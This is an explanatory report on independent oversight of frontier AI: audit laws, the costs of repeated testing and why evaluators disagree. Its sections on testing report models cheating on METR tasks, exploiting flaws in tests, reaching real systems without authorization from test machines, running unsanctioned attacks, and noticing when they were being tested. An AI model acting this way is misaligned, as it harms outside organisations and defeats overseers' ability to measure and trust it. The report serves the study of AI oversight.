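# The costs of independent AI overseers: repeated testing, conflicting verdicts and the choice of lenient evaluators

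## Who checks frontier AI, and what makes two checks independent

Frontier AI oversight means that outsiders check the most capable AI systems and the companies that develop them. The word "frontier" is a little loose, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best in existence. Until recently, these checks depended almost entirely on the goodwill of developers, who decided whom to let in and on what terms. In 2026, several American states passed laws on the subject, and six large companies promised to hire outside auditors.

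Two overseers who fail in different ways can catch dangers that one of them would miss. Decorrelation means deliberately giving overseers separate methods, staff, data or funders so that their failures differ.

### Kinds of overseer

An overseer is any body outside the developer that checks an AI system or the company behind it. Public institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test models, usually without the power to stop a release. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as NPR reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Regulators have the legal power to license, fine or sue, and they often leave the technical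 work to others.

Private auditing firms work for a fee. The consultancy Accenture is entering this market in partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nonprofit evaluators do similar technical work and rely largely on donations. METR, in California, is among the best known of these nonprofits.

The newest kind is the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. IVO is a legal status, so evaluators of the other kinds, such as accounting firms, university laboratories and small nonprofits, could become IVOs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that the idea has support from both major American parties, but few people have worked out how IVOs should obtain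 access, money or qualified staff.

Some overseers never touch a model. The narrower word "evaluator" is for those that test systems themselves or examine a developer's evidence.

### What an evaluation and an audit consist of

An evaluator tests a particular system to answer a question about it, such as whether a model can break into a defended computer network without human help. The evaluator specifies the question and the exact version of the model, chooses relevant tasks, and decides in advance what result would be worrying. The evaluator then tests the model with suitable tools and instructions, since a model that fails because it lacks a tool may succeed once a user supplies it. Finally, the evaluator scores the results and reports how broadly they apply.

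Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new review. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors may run tests, but they also read governance records, interview staff and examine how the company trains its models and guards them against theft. They look beyond the model because a system can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally, or if someone steals it.

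An audit deserves less confidence the more the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth were not yet feasible in January 2026.

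A company can do well on one kind of check and badly on the other. For example, its staff may follow every procedure in its safety policy while its newest model has a dangerous skill that the policy does not cover. An auditor and an evaluator are therefore less likely to overlook the same thing than two auditors with the same checklist, but their verdicts are harder to compare.

### The rules in December 2026

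On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and create board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that no one announced a means of enforcing it.

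Deadlines followed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team for model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

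It is also unclear what sort of work the external auditor will do. The task in the September text is to assess whether controls function, which is an audit. In the December White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring model safety is closer to continuous evaluation, though the phrase may describe only the internal team. A company could probably satisfy the wording with either an audit or continuous evaluation.

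Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring independent checks of frontier AI. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is less than 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

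The Illinois auditor checks developers largely against their own standards. Each developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor confirms that the developer has followed it, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the law in later negotiations.

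California took a different approach with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria and procedures for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows developers to release a system without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. It also makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, which gives developers some reason to want one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered persons from auditing compliance with state law from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

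Connecticut's HB 5222, signed on 2 June 2026, allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme and provides for an outside evaluation of the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Companies that pass verification can cite this as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. Under HB 797, enacted in April 2026, the state's technology and science commission is to assess whether IVOs would be feasible and useful there.

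Two proposals in Congress would establish checks by IVOs at the national level. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 outlines audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI would license, and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo assessments every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Congress had enacted neither proposal by 4 December 2026.

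The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but it does not require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

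By 2028, a company such as OpenAI may have an auditor under the White House accord, another in Illinois, outside evaluators under the European code and government testers at CAISI. None of the terms described above would clearly stop the company from giving the first three jobs to one firm, and even three separate firms might not provide three fully independent checks.

### Organizational independence and error correlation

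Suppose a company hires two firms, and neither holds its shares or takes its instructions. Both have organizational independence, meaning freedom from the money, control and interests of the company they check. Lawmakers generally mean this by "independence". Under SB 813, the Californian agency must consider whether an IVO depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and an IVO may not accept a fee that varies with its findings. In Illinois, neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), also focuses on financial interests and personal conflicts.

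All these tests concern an evaluator's ties to a developer, not its similarity to other evaluators. Two honest firms may run the same public benchmark, recruit from the same small professional circle and read the same documents from the developer. If a model shows a dangerous skill only with a tool that neither firm thought to provide, both will pass it. Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two overseers make the same mistakes on the same systems. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

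A check can also have low error correlation without organizational independence. A developer's in-house team may use unusual methods and notice what outsiders miss, but its managers can withhold the result. Organizational independence protects against distorted or suppressed findings, while low error correlation protects against dangers that every evaluator misses. A rule that secures organizational independence may even make errors more correlated. SB 813 directs the agency to align its procedures with existing audit standards for the sake of "consistency, comparability, and reliability", and evaluators who follow the same procedures are more likely to miss the same problems.

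An overseer's miss rate, m, is the probability that it passes a system that is dangerous. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it objects to a system that is acceptable. Suppose two overseers have the same m, and either can stop a release by objecting. A dangerous system then gets through only if both miss it.

If their errors are unrelated, the chance of that is m × m. If the errors are correlated, there is an addition. Score each overseer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has variance m(1 − m), the two scores have covariance ρm(1 − m), and the probability that both equal 1 is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

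P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a miss rate of m = 0.2, a single overseer lets through 20% of dangerous systems. Two overseers let through 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1. When the first misses a danger, the second catches it with probability (1 − m)(1 − ρ), which is 80%, 40% and 0% in the three cases. To get down to 4% at ρ = 0.5, each overseer would have to cut its miss rate from 20% to about 7.4%.

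Correlation increases the chance of a joint miss by a larger factor when the overseers are better. At a miss rate of m = 0.2, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 triples the chance of a joint miss. At m = 0.02, the same increase multiplies it by about 25, from 0.04% to 1.02%.

These values of ρ are illustrative. Measuring the real figure for two AI overseers would require both overseers' verdicts on many systems known to be dangerous, and a danger that everyone missed enters such a record only after it has come to light. It is also doubtful that ρ could ever fall to 0, because some dangers are harder for every overseer to find. If half of all dangerous systems are easy cases that no competent overseer misses, and each overseer misses 40% of the other half, the average miss rate is still 20%. Even if the two overseers err independently on each hard case, 16% of the hard cases get past both, or 8% of all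 dangerous systems. That is twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all dangerous systems, and it corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

Separate staff and methods can still remove the part of ρ that comes from shared habits, but they also create problems. Evaluators who may not rely on each other's work have to repeat some tests. Overseers whose errors differ will disagree more often, and someone must then turn their conflicting verdicts into one decision. A developer that can choose among several evaluators can go forum shopping, which means picking the one it expects to give the most favourable result. Every additional body also draws on the same small supply of people who know how to examine a frontier system.

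## The cost of testing the same system several times

### Duplication, replication and cumulative burden

When two overseers check the same system, the developer may have to do the same work twice. Duplicated burden is the part of that work that yields no new information. For example, a company may answer one auditor's security questions and then answer nearly identical ones from another in a different format.

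Replication also repeats a test, but it is useful because it checks whether the first result holds. An outside evaluator reruns the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that reruns can expose mistakes in the original testing, biased scoring, or a result that depends on small details of the prompt. Because rerunning everything takes a lot of time and computing, evaluators usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold.

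Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20, and an evaluator makes ten attempts. The chance of seeing no success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten more attempts by a second evaluator lower it to 36%. But the first evaluator could have made all 20 attempts, probably more cheaply, since it had already set up the test. The second evaluator is useful mainly because it might notice that the first one set the test up badly.

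Repeating a test doesn't fix a flaw in the test. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating: about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A second evaluator using the same tasks would probably have had the same difficulty, but one using tasks that are harder to cheat on might have narrowed the range.

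Cumulative burden arises when each overseer requires something different. For example, a company may have to undergo both the Illinois audit of its compliance and the model evaluations under the European code, which do not duplicate each other. Better coordination between overseers does little to reduce this burden. It shrinks only if lawmakers drop a requirement or agree on a common one. Many in the industry want federal law to override state laws to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

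### What a further overseer costs

Few costs for frontier evaluations have been published, and most of the figures are estimates for work not yet done. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels, about $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the hours needed for a proposed pilot in which outsiders would check whether a laboratory's staff still understand research that AI has helped to automate. Two auditors would work full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, and the laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours. These figures exclude the work of giving the auditors access. They also exclude the auditors' two weeks of onboarding, which would add roughly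 160 hours of their time.

The budget of AVERI, the think tank that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, gives a rough idea of what such labour costs. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, 1,000 hours would cost around $230,000. A new public overseer can be much more expensive. CAISI has an operational budget of $15 million, but the think tank IFP estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do its tasks under the federal AI Action Plan.

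The developer doesn't always pay the evaluator. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and free usage. Donors therefore cover most of the labour, and developers cover some of the computing.

Difficult tests are also becoming expensive to build. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Several evaluators could pay for such a benchmark once and share it, but their tests would then have the same blind spots.

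Much of the developer's cost is staff time. OpenAI says it met with Britain's AI Security Institute roughly once a week from May until August 2025, while the institute tried to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and OpenAI strengthened them in response. Another institute doing similar work would need its own meetings. Some preparation can be reused. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide written for outside assessors in general, and the next assessor can use it with almost no extra work. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to review and approve METR's post, and would presumably have to do the same for every other evaluator's report.

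The cost of secure access is also partly one-off. A company can build a system for controlled access once, but it has to vet each evaluator, agree on terms with them, issue them accounts and watch for misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the people with experience of such safeguards may have no time to work on them, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison for outside evaluators. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts to grade the security risks of different kinds of access, which could spare companies from starting each risk assessment from scratch.

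In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An embedded evaluator should need onboarding only once, rather than for every new model, but each additional evaluator would need its own onboarding.

Working with n overseers costs a developer F + nv, where F is the cost of everything it prepares once and v is the average cost of serving one overseer. Neither F nor v falls in proportion to company size, so small developers spend a larger share of their revenue. An audit that costs $500,000 is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 5% for one that earns $10 million. The draft Great American AI Act, like the Illinois law, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audits. A small developer that wants the legal advantages of verification in California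 or Connecticut would still have to pay for it.

### Delay and crowding

The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. If a company releases a new model every two months, a 20-day evaluation takes four weeks, or almost half the time between releases, and three in a row would take longer than the whole interval. The company may also change the model in the meantime and release a version that the evaluators did not test.

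Some evaluators told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks for testing. They can save time by working in parallel, but researchers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, so each additional tester leaves less for the others.

Such crowding could cancel the benefit of a second opinion. If a single evaluator misses 20% of dangerous systems, two evaluators who each miss about 31% let the same share through, assuming their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and either can stop the release. If sharing time and access pushes both miss rates above 31%, the developer pays for a second evaluator and more dangerous systems get through than with one.

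The cost of repeated testing is mostly a concern for the future. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classified 68% of them as internal. With so little outside testing, there are few recorded cases of outsiders repeating each other's work on frontier models. Better figures exist for ordinary AI systems and for medical research.

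### A Canadian estimate

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, estimates the burden on Canadian organizations that have to satisfy federal and provincial AI rules separately. The data come from 15 organizations, five each from the federal, provincial and private sectors. Assessing one system for an average of four jurisdictions takes 12 to 16 weeks and 192 to 256 person-hours. The organizations produce three to five sets of documents, and 60–70% of the content overlaps. When they lack the skills, they also pay outside experts $45,000 to $75,000 per system. They still miss an average of 15% of the requirements.

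Etemad also compared 127 requirements and found 23 that recurred across jurisdictions and only two potential conflicts. Most of the requirements therefore seem cumulative, but organizations seem to duplicate most of the paperwork, describing the same system repeatedly to answer a few different questions about it.

If labour overlapped as much as the documents do, four assessments that shared their common parts would take 1 + 3 × 0.35 = 2.05 times the work of one, about half the work of four separate assessments. Etemad, who works for Scitus Solutions and is promoting the SCITUS framework, reports a similar saving for it. The framework is supposed to cut the time to six to eight weeks, but this claim rests on illustrative scenarios.

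The estimates also call for caution because they come from only fifteen organizations. The total of 12 to 16 weeks is three to four weeks multiplied by four jurisdictions, which assumes that nobody works on two assessments at once. Both labour totals come to exactly 16 hours a week, so they look more like calculations from rounded averages than records of actual projects. The estimates are for AI systems of medium complexity, not frontier models. Frontier evaluators probably spend more of their time on experiments and less on forms, in which case less than 60–70% of the work would overlap. The Canadian figures are more relevant to audits of policies and procedures, where several overseers may well request the same documents.

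### Each test site is also a hazard

Testing a model in more places creates more opportunities for accidents. Evaluators who measure hacking ability often work with models whose usual safeguards are off, to see what the models can do without them. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models in such tests at two outside organizations had reached real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents at Irregular, a private company that tests models for cybersecurity risks. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines had internet access, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two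 organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. According to OpenAI (2026), an OpenAI model also broke into a real website from Irregular's test environment.

*Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity started on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

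Suppose each test site has a 2% chance per year of a serious incident. With five sites and unrelated causes, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The 2% is invented, and the real risk depends on how many tests each site runs and how dangerous they are. Using fewer sites is not always safer, since the faulty setup at Irregular exposed the models of two developers. Keeping all testing in-house would not remove the danger either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found misconfigurations in its own test environments that its models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

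The incidents also made outside testing slower and more expensive. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had resumed the external ones by 31 August. It asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices, including checking before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated and monitoring the model continuously. Evaluators can share the design of these precautions, but each site has to carry them out itself.

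### Single ethics boards in medical research

Medical researchers have measured the cost of repeated review more thoroughly. When several American hospitals took part in the same study, each hospital's ethics board, known as an institutional review board or IRB, traditionally reviewed the same plan. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, recorded the approval process for one observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. It took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or nearly 110 hours per site. Some boards requested changes that increased the risk to participants.

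A central review board can be faster than separate local ones. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) compared cancer research sites that used a central board with sites that used their own. Reviews at sites using the central board took about 34 fewer days and six fewer hours of research staff time, and cost $717 less per initial review. But the central board was expensive to run, and the arrangement had a net cost of around $55,000 a month, partly because many institutions did not use it as intended.

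The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began requiring a single ethics board for most of the multi-site studies it funds on 25 January 2018. The requirement was extended to most other federally supported multi-site studies in January 2020. The change ended many repeat reviews, but hospitals still have to check local matters such as state law, staff training and conflicts of interest, and they sign reliance agreements with the reviewing board. Some of the burden has therefore moved from the ethics boards to other administrators.

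It is less clear whether the quality of review changed. The US Government Accountability Office (2023), in *Institutional Review Boards*, found that the responsible federal agencies had not assessed how effectively IRBs protect research participants. Without that assessment, nobody can say whether the discarded reviews only duplicated others or occasionally caught something important.

The comparison applies best to AI audits that consist mainly of reading documents. The boards in a multi-site study reviewed the same plan under the same federal rules, so they would probably have missed many of the same problems. Two AI evaluators that run different experiments are less likely to miss the same problems, so merging them could leave more undetected. Like the cancer board, a central AI evaluator might also save less than expected at first if developers still had to deal with each of the old overseers.

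### Are the costs small beside a training budget?

Supporters of additional overseers can reply that repeated testing is cheap compared with building a frontier model. If a company spends $100 million on a training run, five audits at $600,000 each add only 3%. This seems right about fees, at least for large developers.

A week's delay could cost a developer more than 30 times as much as one of those audits, since a model expected to bring in $1 billion a year earns about $19 million a week. The loss to society is probably much smaller, because some of the revenue arrives later and some goes to competitors, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, society benefits from the delay. But while testing is voluntary, the developer decides how long evaluators get, and it has good reason to consider its own losses first. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who depend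 on developers for voluntary access "have to stay on their good side", and he sees the short testing windows as a result of this.

Companies can't easily buy more staff time in the short run either. The people who can explain how a company trained its model, or repair a safeguard that an evaluator has broken, are often also preparing the release, and new staff would take months to learn enough. But companies can reassign existing staff. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Evaluators are likely to request far less labour than that. Ten audits at 150 staff hours each would take 1,500 hours, less than one employee's working year.

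A few specialists may have to spend much of this time in the weeks before a release. Overseers could relieve them by reviewing policies, security and past incidents between releases, leaving only the tests that need the final model for those weeks.

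## When independent overseers reach different conclusions

Overseers with separate staff and methods will sometimes disagree about whether a system is dangerous. The developer may then be unsure what to fix, and whoever can stop the release has to decide which overseer to believe. That decision is easier if it is clear why the overseers disagree. They may have measured the same thing in different ways, asked different questions, tolerated different amounts of risk or seen different evidence.

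### Four sources of disagreement

Evaluators who ask the same question can get very different measurements. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes tests of hacking ability that Meta had run with poor methods. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and the model's performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out to have no dangerous hacking skills, but Meta was wrong to think that its own tests had ruled them out. Better methods can usually settle this kind of conflict, since at least one evaluator has made a mistake or given the model too little help.

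Evaluators may also be asking different questions. In June 2026, METR mainly tested what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested what models would do. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined whether models carried out unauthorized attacks during simulated hacking tests, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings don't contradict METR's, because a model can be too weak to automate research and still break rules.

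Results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. UK AISI turned them off for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and someone who tests the public version may see it refuse the same tasks. "Safety" also covers several questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and "contextual harm". Two safety tests can therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong. Improving the tests won't remove such a conflict, but evaluators can clear it up by saying exactly what they tested.

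Disagreements about acceptable risk are harder to resolve than factual ones, because more testing won't settle them. Suppose two evaluators agree that a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. One considers this tolerable. The other considers it too high because, if an attempt costs $10, an attacker can expect to succeed for about $200.

Developers' own safety frameworks often don't settle the matter. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Since the Illinois auditor will check each developer largely against that developer's own framework, the same model could comply at one company and fall short at another. A public authority could set a common threshold. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three American proposals on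 what that authority would decide. The draft Great American AI Act and Anthropic's proposal would have CAISI decide what outcomes count as safe, while OpenAI's would have CAISI set only the audit methods. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, prefers common outcomes. Common methods would reduce conflicts over measurement but would not settle the $200 question.

Finally, evaluators may disagree because they saw different evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when Apollo read the model's written reasoning, 52% of samples contained at least moderate signs that the model knew someone was testing its alignment, against 0% in a comparison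 condition. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen only the reassuring correct answers, and would have needed better access, not a better method, to find those signs.

### What three joint tests found

Government institutes have measured how easily evaluators get different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union, ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 to compare methods.

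*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the differences to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how much text they allowed it to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

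The teams could not close the gap by fixing bugs on a second benchmark, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time improving its instructions and got 82.7. None of these scores was a mistake. The American score is the best guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would see. The teams found it more informative to report the whole range.

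The second exercise, in February 2025, compared automated graders with people. Singapore tested two models in ten languages and used another model to grade the answers, which experts from the network then reviewed. The experts found discrepancies with the automated grading in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language, human reviewers had room for interpretation despite detailed guides (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Some languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, so human error could explain part of the discrepancy.

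In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two AI judges and human annotators decided whether each agent had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans.

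The full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines these rates as the share of tasks on which judge and human gave different pass or fail labels, leaving out tasks that the humans could not assess. The annotators could see the judges' ratings, which may have pulled them towards agreement and made the gaps smaller. However, the judge with the 28% rate supports only English, according to its developer, and a more suitable judge might disagree with humans much less often. An overseer who relies on an AI judge could still easily disagree with one who employs people, even if both watch the same agent do the same tasks.

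In the other part of the July exercise, institutes ran two models on hacking tasks and varied the settings. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. The number of attempts also affected the results. Changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text the model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no additional successes. But the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

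The finding about token limits did not hold for later models. In a UK AISI evaluation that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Two evaluators who stop at different budgets could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either finding the limit of its performance.

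### Standard methods and their price

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is largely about such effects. The company emphasizes the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness preserved the relevant parts of a growing conversation. OpenAI recommends choosing the setup to suit the claim being tested. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack.

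Scoring can matter as much as the setup. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, but lowered this to about six after human reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Two evaluators could therefore have scored the same recorded attempts and published different estimates.

Developers' own reports are hard to compare for similar reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included versions of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer, and found no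 improvement, with o3 and the older o1 both scoring 59%. When the benchmark's creators later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

None of the three reports specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions about the model's capabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a conflicting result from another evaluator refutes a conclusion or only qualifies it.

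In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs in a comparable way, but lets them adapt prompts to each model when they want to know what the model can do. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators could follow it perfectly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

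It seems sensible for evaluators to share scoring rules but choose their own tasks and prompts, because they can then avoid accidental disagreements and still look for different dangers. Standardizing everything would make their errors more correlated. OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. That makes results easier to compare, but if busy evaluators stop at the baseline, they will all miss any capabilities Codex fails to bring out.

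### How much disagreement to expect

Some disagreement is inevitable if a second overseer is to be of any use. Take two overseers with the same miss rate m and error correlation ρ. The probability that both miss a danger is m² + ρm(1 − m). Subtracting this from m gives the probability that only the first misses it, which is m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). The second is equally likely to be the only one to miss it, so on dangerous systems

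P(disagreement) = 2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

If either overseer can stop the release, adding the second reduces the share of missed dangers from m to the probability that both miss, a reduction of m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). The disagreement rate is exactly twice this reduction, because the second overseer catches what the first missed in only half of the disagreements. In the other half, the first catches the danger and would have stopped the release alone.

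With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the overseers disagree on 16% of dangerous systems, and adding the second overseer reduces the share missed from 20% to 12%. At ρ = 1 they never disagree, and the second catches nothing new. A long record of agreement may therefore mean that both overseers are excellent, that they share the same blind spots, or that one follows the other.

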